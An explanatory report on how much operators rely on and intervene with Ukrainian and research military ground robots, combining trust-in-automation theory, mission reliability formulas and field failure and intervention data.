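# Operator reliance and human intervention in autonomous military robotic missions

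## Military robots, their operators and what each controls

A military robot is an uncrewed vehicle that an armed force sends to do a job in place of soldiers, on land, at sea or in the air. Most can do part of the job by themselves. A human operator controls or supervises the rest from a distance and steps in when something goes wrong. Reliance is how much of the job the operator leaves to the robot. An intervention is any operator action during the mission that changes what the robot would otherwise have done, from lowering the speed on a muddy stretch to steering by hand for an hour.

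Robots of different kinds sometimes work together. In July 2026 a Ukrainian uncrewed boat carried a ground robot to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit on the Black Sea and released it on the shore, where it engaged targets with a machine gun. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) recounts the raid mainly to point out how unusual it was. The typical uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) carries cargo. In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of ground robots, about 95 percent of robot tasks are logistics or evacuation, and 2 percent are combat.

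### A resupply run from planning to return

Large trucks can bring supplies only as far as distribution points in the rear. From there, according to Bidochko, soldiers move the loads onto pickups, then onto all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally onto their own backs. Each transfer shrinks the load and creates a pattern that Russian reconnaissance can detect. The UGV takes over near the end of the chain, carrying ammunition, water or batteries from the last place a crewed vehicle can reach at tolerable risk to the position that needs them.

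Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) describes a ground robot's run for the Lava regiment, part of Ukraine's Khartiia corps, in the Kharkiv sector. Before the mission, a separate scanning system traveled the route with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, to collect data for a 3D model of the terrain. When planning the route, the operator can adjust it and set a speed for each section.

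Once the robot sets off, its cameras detect the road, the road edges and any obstacles, and the software selects the maneuvers. On the Lava run, the software drove 93 percent of a 20-kilometer route and the operator drove the remaining 1.4 kilometers. Militarnyi, a Ukrainian defense news site, does not explain why the operator took over, though the reason would be more informative about the software than the percentage is. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026), which may describe the same drive, adds that the crew was free to watch for mines and Russian drones while the robot followed its route.

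Off-road navigation is harder for the software. AI KIT, a navigation module from the Ukrainian manufacturer Tencore, searches for a passable route or for tracks left by other vehicles. According to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026), it uses an obstacle's size and nature to judge whether the robot can get past, without identifying the obstacle as, for example, a fallen tree or a wrecked truck. At night and in bad weather, it uses a thermal camera.

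A person or a machine has to unload the cargo at the destination. Tencore's TerMIT robot can carry modules that unload it automatically, but the company has had no requests for a robot that unloads itself while out of contact. The robot then drives back, empty or carrying a casualty, over ground no safer than on the way out. The round trip can take most of a day. Bidochko reports that near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a Bizon ground robot took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier from about 12 kilometers away.

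A robot's run depends on the vehicle, its sensors, the driving software, the communications link and the operator. Böhm, Nohel and Zahradníček (2026), in *Combat UGVs in Recent Operations*, also count the command structure, logistic support and tactical procedures as parts of the same system. They reason that a robot quickly stops being useful if it loses its link, gets stuck or takes up too much of its operator's attention, however good the platform is.

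Each part of the system has limits. Most ground robots run on wheels or tracks because these are simple, cheap and easy to repair, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026). However, these robots cannot cross ground that a soldier could climb or wade through. Satellite positioning becomes less accurate in forest. Driving software needs a lot of computing power. Engineers can put the computer on the robot, which makes the robot more expensive, or at the base, which makes the robot depend on the link. The link may be a radio, a satellite service such as Starlink or a fiber-optic cable that unrolls behind the vehicle. Jamming can cut a radio link but has no effect on a cable, though a cable limits the robot's range and shrapnel can sever it. The operator knows only what the sensors pick up and the link carries.

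### The modes of control

There are several ways to divide the driving between the operator and the software. Four modes cover most of them.

| Mode | What the operator does | What the software does | Link needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Steers directly, usually through the robot's cameras | Little beyond carrying out commands | Continuous, with video |
| Waypoints | Marks a series of points on a map | Steers from each point to the next | At the start and for any change |
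| Supervised autonomy | Watches, redirects and can take over | Drives and deals with ordinary obstacles | Good enough to watch and to take over |
| Full autonomy | Nothing after launch | Carries out the mission, including its response to trouble | None |

Waypoint driving and supervised autonomy look alike on an open road but differ when a fallen tree blocks the route between two waypoints. A robot that only follows waypoints stops at the tree or hits it, and the operator has to find a way around. Under supervised autonomy, the software looks for a detour while the operator watches and decides whether to let it continue.

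A single resupply run can use all four. The operator steers the loaded robot out of a crowded yard by hand, then gives it a list of points along a familiar track. Further on, shelling has changed the ground, so the software chooses its own path while the operator watches. The link drops behind a ridge, and the robot drives for ten minutes with nobody able to correct it. Full autonomy strictly means a whole mission without operator input, but the software must handle the same tasks during those ten minutes. The link returns near the position, and the operator takes over again for the last hundred meters.

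This is why scales that assign a level of autonomy to a vehicle fit military robots poorly. The best-known scale rates road cars from 0 to 5. At level 3 the car may still ask the driver to take over, and by level 4 it may have no steering wheel, as Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) summarize in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*. Such a level is a fixed property of the car, but the mode of control on a resupply run can change several times in an hour, sometimes by the operator's choice and sometimes not, as at the ridge.

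### What operators use in Ukraine now

As of 2026, operators still remotely drive most ground robots in the war in Ukraine. An April commentary from RAND describes autonomy as helping with particular tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions on the operator's screen, but not yet replacing the driver. Böhm and colleagues reach the same judgment in a September conference paper comparing Syria, Gaza and Ukraine. Neither source gives a figure for the share of robots driven remotely. New teleoperated vehicles are still arriving. *Ukraine's army is turning Humvees into remote-controlled vehicles connected by Starlink* (Amir, September 2026) reports on one such conversion.

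The newest reports show software taking over more of the driving. Of the two main examples, the Lava run is better documented because its report gives the distance and how much of the driving the software and the operator each did. The commander of the regiment's UGV battalion described the operator's role as changing from driver to dispatcher. Soldiers of the Achilles brigade used TerMIT robots with AI KIT on a combat mission in late August 2026, over a route that took 17 hours. Tencore called it the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground platforms. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, notes that in an interview published on November 11 the company had called its first combat mission only "maybe" a world first. Militarnyi's account of the Achilles mission gives neither the distance nor the number of operator interventions,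 so the 17 hours can't show how much of the driving the software did.

Tencore is still developing robots that keep moving without operator input, communications or GPS, and it considers this the missing capability for most of the missions that customers have requested. Customers therefore want something close to full autonomy, at least for stretches of a route, but the technology is at an early stage. Two well-publicized drives are too few to change the general picture, since Ukrainian ground robots had carried out more than 100,000 frontline missions by August 20, 2026.

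### Trust and reliance

When software can do some of the driving, the operator has to decide whether to let it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automatic systems, gives the standard account of that decision. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual’s goals" when there is uncertainty and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behavior of handing the task to the machine or taking it back.

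Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a chain borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the machine shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. Strictly, they define trust as the attitude, while reliance is the action. For an operator with a particular robot and task, trust can be treated as the belief that the robot will do what the task needs with little loss of precision, because separating belief from action matters much more than separating belief from attitude.

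Operators do not always rely on the software they trust, or trust the software they rely on. An operator who trusts the driving software may still steer by hand if the stretch is short and switching modes would take longer than driving it. Another may doubt the software but let it drive because they are busy listening to three people on the radio. Hobbs and colleagues cite research in which people under a very high workload tended to rely on an automated assistant that they did not trust. A record of whether the operator or the software was steering at each moment therefore shows reliance, but is weak evidence of whether the operator trusted the software.

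Trust is calibrated when it matches the robot's real ability. Over-trust is believing the robot more capable than it is for the task at hand, and under-trust (Lee and See call it distrust) is believing it less capable. Both depend on the task. Suppose a robot follows gravel tracks reliably but is poor at judging the depth of water. An operator who thinks of it as "pretty good" overall will over-trust it at the ford and may under-trust it on the track. In Lee and See's terms, functional specificity is how far a person's trust distinguishes between a machine's separate functions, and resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. An operator whose confidence hardly changes between a dry road and deep snow has poor resolution.

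In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as relying too much on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly, and disuse as neglecting or underusing it. They found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for many hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

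Hobbs and colleagues link over-trust to a risk of misuse and under-trust to a risk of disuse. That is a fair rule of thumb, but the overloaded operator above is an exception, relying on the software despite doubting it. If the software then drives the robot into a ditch, that is misuse without over-trust. Explaining the robot's limitations to the operator would not have prevented it, but a second operator or less radio traffic might have.

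### Two meanings of "more elaborate"

A robotic mission can be more elaborate in two different ways, and perhaps only one of them makes it riskier.

In a simple mission, a robot drives five kilometers, unloads and comes back. A more complicated one might have it cross a stream, leave half its load at each of two positions, pick up a casualty and return by a different road. That mission would be just as complicated if an operator steered the robot by hand the whole way.

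Alternatively, the robot can have more autonomous functions. On the same five-kilometer errand, software takes over from the operator in finding the route, avoiding obstacles and tipping out the cargo, but the number of steps stays the same. Whether this makes failure more likely depends on whether the operator or the software does each step better, and on whether the operator understands what the software is doing well enough to notice when it goes wrong.

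The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007), from the US standards institute NIST, allows for the same distinction. It rates a system along three dimensions, which RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* lists as mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence. The framework combines these measurements into a single autonomy level, but keeping them separate is more useful for assessing risk, since a unit can change one without changing the others. For example, the same mission with the same software becomes harder at night or in snow.

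In practice the dimensions tend to be correlated. Long routes are more likely to run beyond a dependable link, so units most want driving software for long missions. If long runs with a lot of software fail more often than short teleoperated ones, that comparison alone can't separate the effects of distance and software. Adding a function can also add a step. On the Lava run, the driving software relied on a 3D model of the terrain, so the unit first had to send a scanner along the whole route to get one.

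## Why longer and more complicated missions fail more often

A robot on a resupply run has to leave the yard, follow the track, cross the stream, find the position, unload and return, and any failure that nobody corrects ends the mission. A longer mission has more steps that can fail, so it would fail more often than a short one even if none of its steps were harder.

### Multiplying the steps

If each of a mission's n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all of them succeed is pⁿ. At 98 percent per step, a mission of 5 steps succeeds about 90 percent of the time and a mission of 20 steps about 67 percent. *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey of AI-driven robots, gives 36 percent for 50 steps at the same rate.

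Small changes in the reliability of each step have a large effect on a mission's chance of success. Raising the probability that each step succeeds from 98 to 99 percent raises the chance of completing a 20-step mission from 67 to 82 percent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that even at 99 percent per step, the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps.

The number of steps in a mission depends on how a planner divides it. Splitting "cross the stream" into entering, crossing and leaving would not make the mission riskier, because each piece would be more likely to succeed than the whole crossing. Adding steps lowers the mission's chance of success, which is the product of the steps' chances, only if those steps add work.

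### Adding rescue

A mission can sometimes recover from a failed step. The robot may back out of mud, or the operator may take over and steer around a tree. If p is the probability that a step succeeds without recovery and r is the probability of recovering from a failure, the chance of getting through the step rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. When p is 98 percent and r is 80 percent, that chance is 99.6 percent.

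| Steps | Success without rescue | Success with rescue | Successful missions that needed a rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 98% | 8% |
| 20 | 67% | 92% | 28% |
| 50 | 36% | 82% | 56% |

The last column shows that successful missions depend more on human intervention as they get longer. Most successful five-step missions never needed help, but more than half of successful 50-step missions would have failed without it.

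A failed step can be rescued only if someone or something notices the failure, so *Physical AI* splits r into the probability of detecting a failure and the probability of rescuing the step once the failure is detected. If the system detects 90 percent of failures and rescues 80 percent of those, the 50-step mission succeeds 76 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent if it detects every failure. The survey uses these figures as an illustration, not as measurements of any robot.

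*RoboVerify* (2026) models a rescue as several rounds of looking, deciding and acting, all of which must succeed. If each round succeeds 90 percent of the time, a five-round rescue succeeds only 59 percent of the time. A single value of r is therefore too optimistic for missions whose failures tend to take several rounds to fix.

### Failures over time

Counting steps works well for fording and unloading, but counting time is easier for hours of driving. If a robot is equally likely to fail in any minute, the chance that it runs for a time t without failing is R(t) = exp(−t/MTBF), where MTBF (mean time between failures) is the average operating time from one failure to the next. The formula is the same multiplication as before, with the mission cut into very short steps.

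With a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 6 hours, a robot gets through a two-hour mission without failing about 72 percent of the time, and through a six-hour mission only 37 percent of the time. With an MTBF of 20 hours, it completes the two-hour mission without failing 90 percent of the time. For a 90 percent chance of finishing a 17-hour route like the Achilles brigade's without a failure, a robot would need an MTBF of about 160 hours.

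R(t) is the probability that no failure occurs, so it does not count missions that succeed after a rescue. If 80 percent of failures end in a rescue, only the other 20 percent can end the mission. The two-hour mission at an MTBF of 6 hours then succeeds about 94 percent of the time.

The formula's weakness is its constant failure rate. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu, 2005) instead varies the rate with operating conditions. For example, a robot that spends an hour on gravel, where its MTBF is 20 hours, and then an hour in mud, where its MTBF is 6 hours, has an 81 percent chance of no failure.

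Field data suggest that it is better to let the intervention rate vary with the terrain than to treat it as constant. Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues (2025), in *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots*, sent four-legged robots on 16 survey missions in European forests. They describe the gaps between interventions as Poisson-distributed, the pattern expected from a constant rate. But they also observed that operators intervened often during some parts of a mission and hardly at all in others, which looks more like a varying rate.

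### What the formulas leave out

Both formulas treat each step, or each minute, as a fresh start. Real missions break this assumption in several ways.

Some errors build up with distance. A robot that works out its position from its own movement adds a little error with every meter, so it may cross the first narrow bridge easily but miss the fifth. Mattamala and colleagues corrected this drift with software that compared each new laser scan with earlier scans taken within 10 to 15 meters. Their robots walked back and forth as if mowing a lawn, which gave the software many chances to recognize a place. A supply robot driving one way to a forward position gives the software far fewer chances to do this.

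Errors can also build up inside a computer. In the last days of the Gulf War, a US Patriot air defense system failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts that a timing error in the software made the system's tracking less precise the longer it ran without a restart. A short test would not have revealed the problem.

One fault can disable several functions. In *PIVOT*, Jiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a ground robot that used its lidar both to locate itself and to judge the terrain ahead, so mud on the lidar could have disabled both functions. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant, which in 2011 lost grid power in an earthquake and then 12 of its 13 backup generators in the resulting tsunami.

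When failures at different steps share a cause, the product formula can underestimate mission success. Suppose one robot in 50 sets out with a bad battery and fails at every step, while the others never fail. Each step then succeeds 98 percent of the time, and so does the whole 20-step mission, because the same few robots account for all the failures. Failed missions are harder to rescue, though, because retrying a step does not help a robot with a bad battery.

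The way a robot completes one step can also make a later step fail. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that robot skills that work reliably alone often fail when run in sequence, because of dependencies missing from the model. A robot that parks facing uphill has completed its drive but may not be able to tip out its cargo.

Software modules can interact unexpectedly, particularly when different companies make them. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an uncrewed boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix the software, a boat from another manufacturer ran into the stalled one. In an earlier test, an uncrewed vessel under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. According to StratNews Global's version of the story, both incidents involved human error as well as software failures,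 including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

Finally, missions can fail under conditions that nobody tested. Scharre recounts that eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Although the date line was well known, testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

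More testing helps, but progress is slow. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. At that rate, a program of a million lines would still contain 100 to 500 errors. Physical trials are even less conclusive. *Physical AI* notes that after 20 successes without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that a step works at least 98 percent of the time would take 149 trials without a failure, and the result would apply only to the conditions tested.

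### Perrow and Scharre on complex systems

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of how small failures combine into large ones. He started from the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and classified systems by their interactive complexity and coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents* describes interactive complexity as the potential for "unfamiliar or unplanned and unexpected interactions" between components. Coupling is tight when one failure quickly leads to the next, leaving people little time or room to improvise. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable, and in that sense "normal," in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

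In Scharre's account of the accident, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. Each fault was minor, and nobody calculating the plant's reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of its parts, as if they were independent, would have anticipated this combination.

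Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applies this account to autonomous weapons. He writes that more sophisticated software can handle more situations, but its operators find it harder to predict when it will fail. He also treats a system's complexity as independent of its type of human control, so a simple machine can run unsupervised while a very complicated one waits for approval at every step.

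His case against full autonomy therefore depends on how much damage a failing system can do before someone corrects it, not on how often it fails. He allows that autonomous weapons might fail less often than weapons under human control. For a supply robot, the damage could be measured by how far it drives the wrong way before its operator notices.

A second Patriot accident, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, shows the kind of interaction he has in mind. Interference probably created a false missile track on the system's display. The operator brought the battery to "ready" without realizing or remembering that in its current mode it would then fire by itself. The battery fired a missile that hit a US Navy jet and killed the pilot. Such combinations are rare, but with 60 batteries deployed and 41,000 coalition sorties, there were many chances for one to occur.

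How much this applies to ground robots depends mostly on coupling. A slow UGV on a quiet track can usually stop while its operator works out what is wrong, so Perrow's theory does not predict disaster there. Stopping under drone surveillance may get the robot destroyed, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight at all.

The theory also has critics, and its weakest part is the claim that accidents are "inevitable". By the exponential formula, any machine with a failure rate above zero will eventually fail, even a very simple one. The more useful claim is that nobody can calculate a complex system's failure rate in advance. Some accidents also only appear to be normal in Perrow's sense. *Machine Failing* argues that Dhahran was not a normal accident, because specialists already understood the timing error and had written a patch. They had not treated the patch as urgent because they did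 not expect anyone to run the computer for so long. Better management could have prevented the failure.

### When a more elaborate robot fails less

Perrow warned that safety precautions can cause new kinds of accident by adding complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown. But not every added part makes a robot less reliable. A new part adds a way to fail if the mission needs it to work, while one that serves only as a backup can keep another failure from ending the mission.

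If each robot has a 67 percent chance of delivering a load, sending two raises the chance that at least one gets through to 89 percent, provided that their failures are independent. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives the same formula for redundant software services but warns that providers with the same model and data may fail together. Two identical robots on the same muddy track may also fail together.

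Spare parts may be a better use of money than spare robots. In a 2005 workshop paper on repairable robot teams, Stancliff and colleagues found that teams carrying spare components did better than teams with spare whole robots in a simple example mission. Their *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams* (2006) shows that using cheaper, less reliable components and carrying spares can cut a mission's cost significantly. Both results come from calculations, and a repair in the field needs a person or machine to do it.

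Retries can help even more. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) considers a robot that succeeds at each step 85 percent of the time and can try each step up to five times. Without retries, it would complete a 20-step mission only 4 percent of the time. If a checker judges each attempt correctly 90 percent of the time, and the attempts are independent, step success rises to 98 percent and mission success to 67 percent. More attempts would add almost nothing, since nearly all the remaining failures are ones the checker mistook for successes. Retries also don't help if every attempt fails for the same reason, such as a bank that is too steep.

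Failed actions delay a mission even when the robot recovers from them. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) reports 1,000 simulated trials of a rover planner that could replan when an action failed. Every trial reached its goal, although single actions succeeded only about 85 percent of the time. When that rate was halved, 991 trials still finished, but the median number of planning episodes rose from 4 to 16. A lunar rover may have time for the extra planning, but a supply robot within range of enemy drones often doesn't.

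Jiao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that more software can mean fewer failures. They ran one ground robot repeatedly over a 1,277-meter route with two versions of its navigation software. The simpler version assessed terrain by shape alone and tended to treat tall grass as impassable. The more elaborate version did the same, but when it could find no path, it used a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text, to assess whether the robot could drive through the obstacle. Interventions fell from 11 to 3 per traversal. Eight of the original 11 were for unnecessary stops, and the other three were for a closed gate, a fallen branch and a human dummy.

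The improvement has two drawbacks that matter more to an army than to a research team. The average traversal took 65 minutes instead of 45, so the robot would spend longer in view of the enemy. The robot also reached the vision-language model over the internet, so it would lose this fallback if the connection dropped.

### Separating difficulty from autonomy

Hard missions may fail more often regardless of whether software or a human is driving. Suppose both succeed on 60 percent of hard missions and 95 percent of easy ones. If a unit gives the software 80 hard missions and 20 easy ones, and gives its human drivers 20 hard and 80 easy, the software will succeed 67 percent of the time and the drivers 88 percent, even though they perform equally well on missions of the same difficulty.

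The shortest of the 16 forest survey missions lasted four minutes and needed four interventions, in summer undergrowth about half a meter high. The longest lasted 21 minutes and needed eight, on flat ground in winter. The shortest mission therefore needed more than twice as many interventions per minute. Mattamala and colleagues caution against strong claims about their system's autonomy because the software and the conditions both changed between campaigns.

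A fair comparison keeps the robot, route, load and weather the same and changes only who drives. If a unit can't repeat the same route, it can group missions by difficulty beforehand and choose the mode of control at random within each group. The work of Jiao and colleagues is a good example because they reported each part of the route separately. In the parking lot, the robot needed no help with or without the extra software. With the software, interventions fell from three to none on the grass and from five to two in the woods. The benefit depended on the terrain, so a test in the parking lot alone would have shown no benefit.

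The experiment compared two kinds of software, so a unit choosing between software and teleoperation needs a third set of runs with an operator steering by hand. Counting interventions would not work for those runs, because the operator is in control throughout. Delivery, damage, time taken and how often the robot got stuck can be compared across software and teleoperated runs.

It also helps to record why each failure happened. On a long run described in *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025), a robot needed eight interventions. Wet ground and tires with too little grip caused five, and a human driver could also have failed in those conditions. Small trees in the sensors' blind spots caused two. The planning software caused one by smoothing out two tight turns between trees.

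A dispute about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer, shows why the effect of mission length must be measured separately from that of difficulty. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a person would need to do it. Ord withdrew the idea in 2026, concluding that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the usual data cannot establish whether it does. If every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder than others, the hard ones fail early and mostly easy ones are left, so the overall rate appears to fall. Mission logs pooled from different routes have the same problem, because routes can also differ in difficulty.

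Repeating each mission several times helps show whether failures come from differences between routes or from chance within each run. If a robot succeeds nine times in ten on one route and once in ten on another, the routes differ, but if it succeeds five times in ten on both, chance matters more. Zhao also recommends running the same task at two lengths and comparing the part they share. In each of four experiments with two language models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps. Robots may have a physical version of this problem. A robot that carries a larger battery for a 20-kilometer run might do worse over the first five kilometers than it would on a five-kilometer run. Multiplying step probabilities measured on short runs would then overstate its chances of completing the long one.

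## How often robots fail in field tests and in combat

The reliability formulas require field data, and the public records use three different measures. Researchers in the early 2000s counted breakdowns per hour. Those running recent navigation trials count how often an operator steps in, and the Ukrainian government counts missions. A robot can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Breakdowns in early military and rescue robots

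In *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, Carlson and Murphy (2003) report two years of failure data on 13 robots from three manufacturers, used in a variety of environments. The robots ran for an average of 8 hours between failures. Their availability, the share of time a robot is fit for use, was below 50 percent.

Engineers usually calculate availability as the MTBF divided by the sum of the MTBF and the average downtime. By that formula, an availability below 50 percent means that the average failure put a robot out of action for more than 8 hours, longer than it had run beforehand. A unit would need more than two such robots to have one ready on average.

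The next year, Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004), in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, extended the data to 15 robots and three years. The mean time between failures (MTBF) had risen to 24 hours and availability to 54 percent, which implies about 20 hours of downtime per failure. They warned that these averages do not reliably predict future failures, because the times between failures varied so widely. Chance alone would produce some of that variation. Even if every robot failed at the same constant rate, with an MTBF of 24 hours, about one gap in ten would be shorter than two and a half hours and one in twelve longer than 60.

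*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined 10 studies covering 15 robot models. One study came from the rescue work at the World Trade Center in 2001, and another followed 13 robots in regular use for two years. The other eight were field tests by an evaluation office at Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base in Missouri. Across these studies, the mean time between failures (MTBF) was between 6 and 20 hours. In one, the 1997 PANTHER study, 35 failures occurred in 32 days.

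Carlson (2004) points out in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* that part of the spread from 6 to 20 hours comes from how each study defined a failure. A robot that drives back slowly on a damaged track may count as a failure in one study and a success in another.

The main source of failure varied from study to study. In the 2003 data, the platform itself caused 42 percent of the field robots' failures and the control system 29 percent. A year later, the control system was the largest source, at 32 percent. In one study covered by the 2005 paper, half of the failures came from effectors, the parts that move the robot or handle objects, such as tracks and arms. In another, 54 percent came from the control system. Common causes included unstable control systems, platforms designed for a narrow range of conditions, short radio range and too little bandwidth for video. Video bandwidth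 matters most when someone steers through a camera, so people were probably driving many of these robots. The early failure rates therefore reflect the reliability of vehicles and radio links much more than that of driving software.

Carlson's thesis also covers human error. It classifies 44 representative failures from 13 studies and finds that slips were more common than mistakes. A slip is a correct intention carried out wrongly, such as pressing the wrong button, while a mistake is a wrong plan carried out as intended. Because the 44 failures were selected as examples, they can't be used to estimate what share of all failures people caused.

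An operator who overrates a robot and sends it into deep water has made a mistake, not a slip. Over-trust could therefore explain only mistakes, which were the less common type of human failure in Carlson's collection. Clearer controls might have prevented more of these human failures than a better understanding of the robot would have.

In two of the studies Carlson reviewed, crews could repair about two-thirds of the failures in the field. In another, 94 percent of failures stopped the robot's task until someone repaired the robot. Field repair is little help when a supply robot breaks down under enemy drones, ten kilometers from the nearest mechanic. All these robots are more than 20 years old, so their mean time between failures is a historical baseline, not an estimate for newer robots such as the TerMIT or Bizon.

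### Interventions in recent off-road trials

Trials of off-road driving software usually count interventions, but researchers define them differently. *FLINT* (2026) counts every interval in which the operator switches off autonomous driving with a deadman switch, whatever the reason. In *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026), an operator intervenes only when the robot is about to drive into dangerous terrain or has committed to a route that would force it to double back to reach the goal.

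The two teams could give the same software different scores. If a robot stops in front of harmless tall grass and the operator drives it through, that counts as an intervention under the *FLINT* definition but not clearly under the narrower rule. If the robot enters a dead end, the narrower rule requires an immediate intervention, while an operator in the *FLINT* trial could wait to see whether the robot found its own way out.

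*TravSUITE* (2026) counts collisions separately from other interventions because better planning and backtracking can fix many cases in which a vehicle merely stops making progress, but not collisions. Its test vehicle was a full-size all-terrain vehicle on a snowy course of about 1.4 kilometers, and a safety operator drove it past any obstacle the software could not handle. Separating collisions is also useful to an army, because a stalled robot can wait for its operator if it is not under fire, but one that has hit a tree may need towing.

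The clearest figures per kilometer come from trials funded by the Army Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. For *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026), Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues drove a Warthog ground robot over seven routes in Texas at up to 2 meters per second. They compared a simpler version of the software, which planned from what the robot's sensors could detect nearby, with one that added a long-range planner to choose a route in advance from satellite images, aerial lidar and maps.

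On the four routes where both versions ran, the simpler one needed 14 interventions, or one every 135 meters, and the one with the long-range planner needed two, or one every 876 meters. On one route, the simpler version could not detect the flat ground beyond a levee, so the robot climbed the embankment and came dangerously close to the water. With the long-range planner, the robot went around the embankment.

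The true difference may be larger, because Viswanath and colleagues did not run the simpler version on the other three routes, where it would probably have done worst. They considered it too dangerous near quarry edges and over long distances. An army's statistics will similarly understate how often weaker robots fail if it keeps them off hard routes.

At 2 meters per second, a robot covers 876 meters in just over seven minutes. An intervention every seven minutes is not directly comparable to an MTBF of 6 to 20 hours, because the two figures measure different events. Carlson and Murphy counted breakdowns, while the Texas team counted the times a person had to help after the robot met an obstacle or strayed far from its route, which could happen often without anything on the robot breaking.

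Some studies report the share of a run that the software drove. In the trial by Jiao and colleagues, adding the vision-language model raised that share from 59.6 to 97.0 percent, and from 22.7 to 92.6 percent in the woods. The best version in *FLINT* reached 99.0 percent. Another version in the same trial had the longest stretch without an intervention, 810 meters in 22 minutes, which is slower than walking pace.

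If a robot operates autonomously for 99 percent of a two-hour run, the remaining 72 seconds could be a single takeover or a dozen lasting six seconds each, and the operator would have to be paying attention for every one.

*FLINT* also gives a reason to distrust tests that use only recorded images. The version trained on human-labeled images did best on a standard set of off-road pictures, but in the field it did worse than two versions trained on labels the robot generated itself.

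### Missions lost over a long distance

*Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) reports whether a robot completed its missions, which an intervention count does not show. The team, from the University of Pennsylvania and the Army Research Laboratory, gave a small ground robot instructions in everyday English. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, turned each instruction into steps and revised the plan as the robot reported what it found. The number of calls to the model gives a rough count of those steps.

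| Mission | Distance | Calls to the model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for activity near the red houses | 1,200 m | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Inspect a black vehicle | 231 m | 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Check whether a bridge is blocked | 265 m | 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Look for activity near a gate | 132 m | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Find a parking lot near the bridge | 450 m | 3 | 1 of 1 |

Both failures happened on the longest mission. In one, the robot lost track of its position after a gust of wind blew leaves around its lidar, and it could not recover. In the other, the robot lost communications and could no longer reach the language model, which ran on a remote server. Cladera and colleagues attribute both failures to the large scale of the environment.

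Eleven runs allow only a rough check. If every run had been equally risky, both failures would have fallen among the three long runs only about 5 percent of the time. If every meter had been equally risky, that would have happened about 40 percent of the time. The results fit the simple explanation that a longer drive gives leaves and lost signals more chances to end it. They do not suggest that the long mission was harder per meter, and it needed no more planning steps than the shortest one.

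In a second experiment, having a map made more difference than distance. The robot had to find and report on a chemical spill about 100 meters away. Without a map, it failed in all three attempts. With a map that a drone overhead was still building, it succeeded in five of six attempts, and with a complete map made from satellite images, it succeeded in all three.

The robot without a map drove autonomously 94.6 percent of the time but never found the spill. Its driving was mostly fine, but it explored the wrong places. An operator who judged it by how rarely it needed steering would have trusted it far too much.

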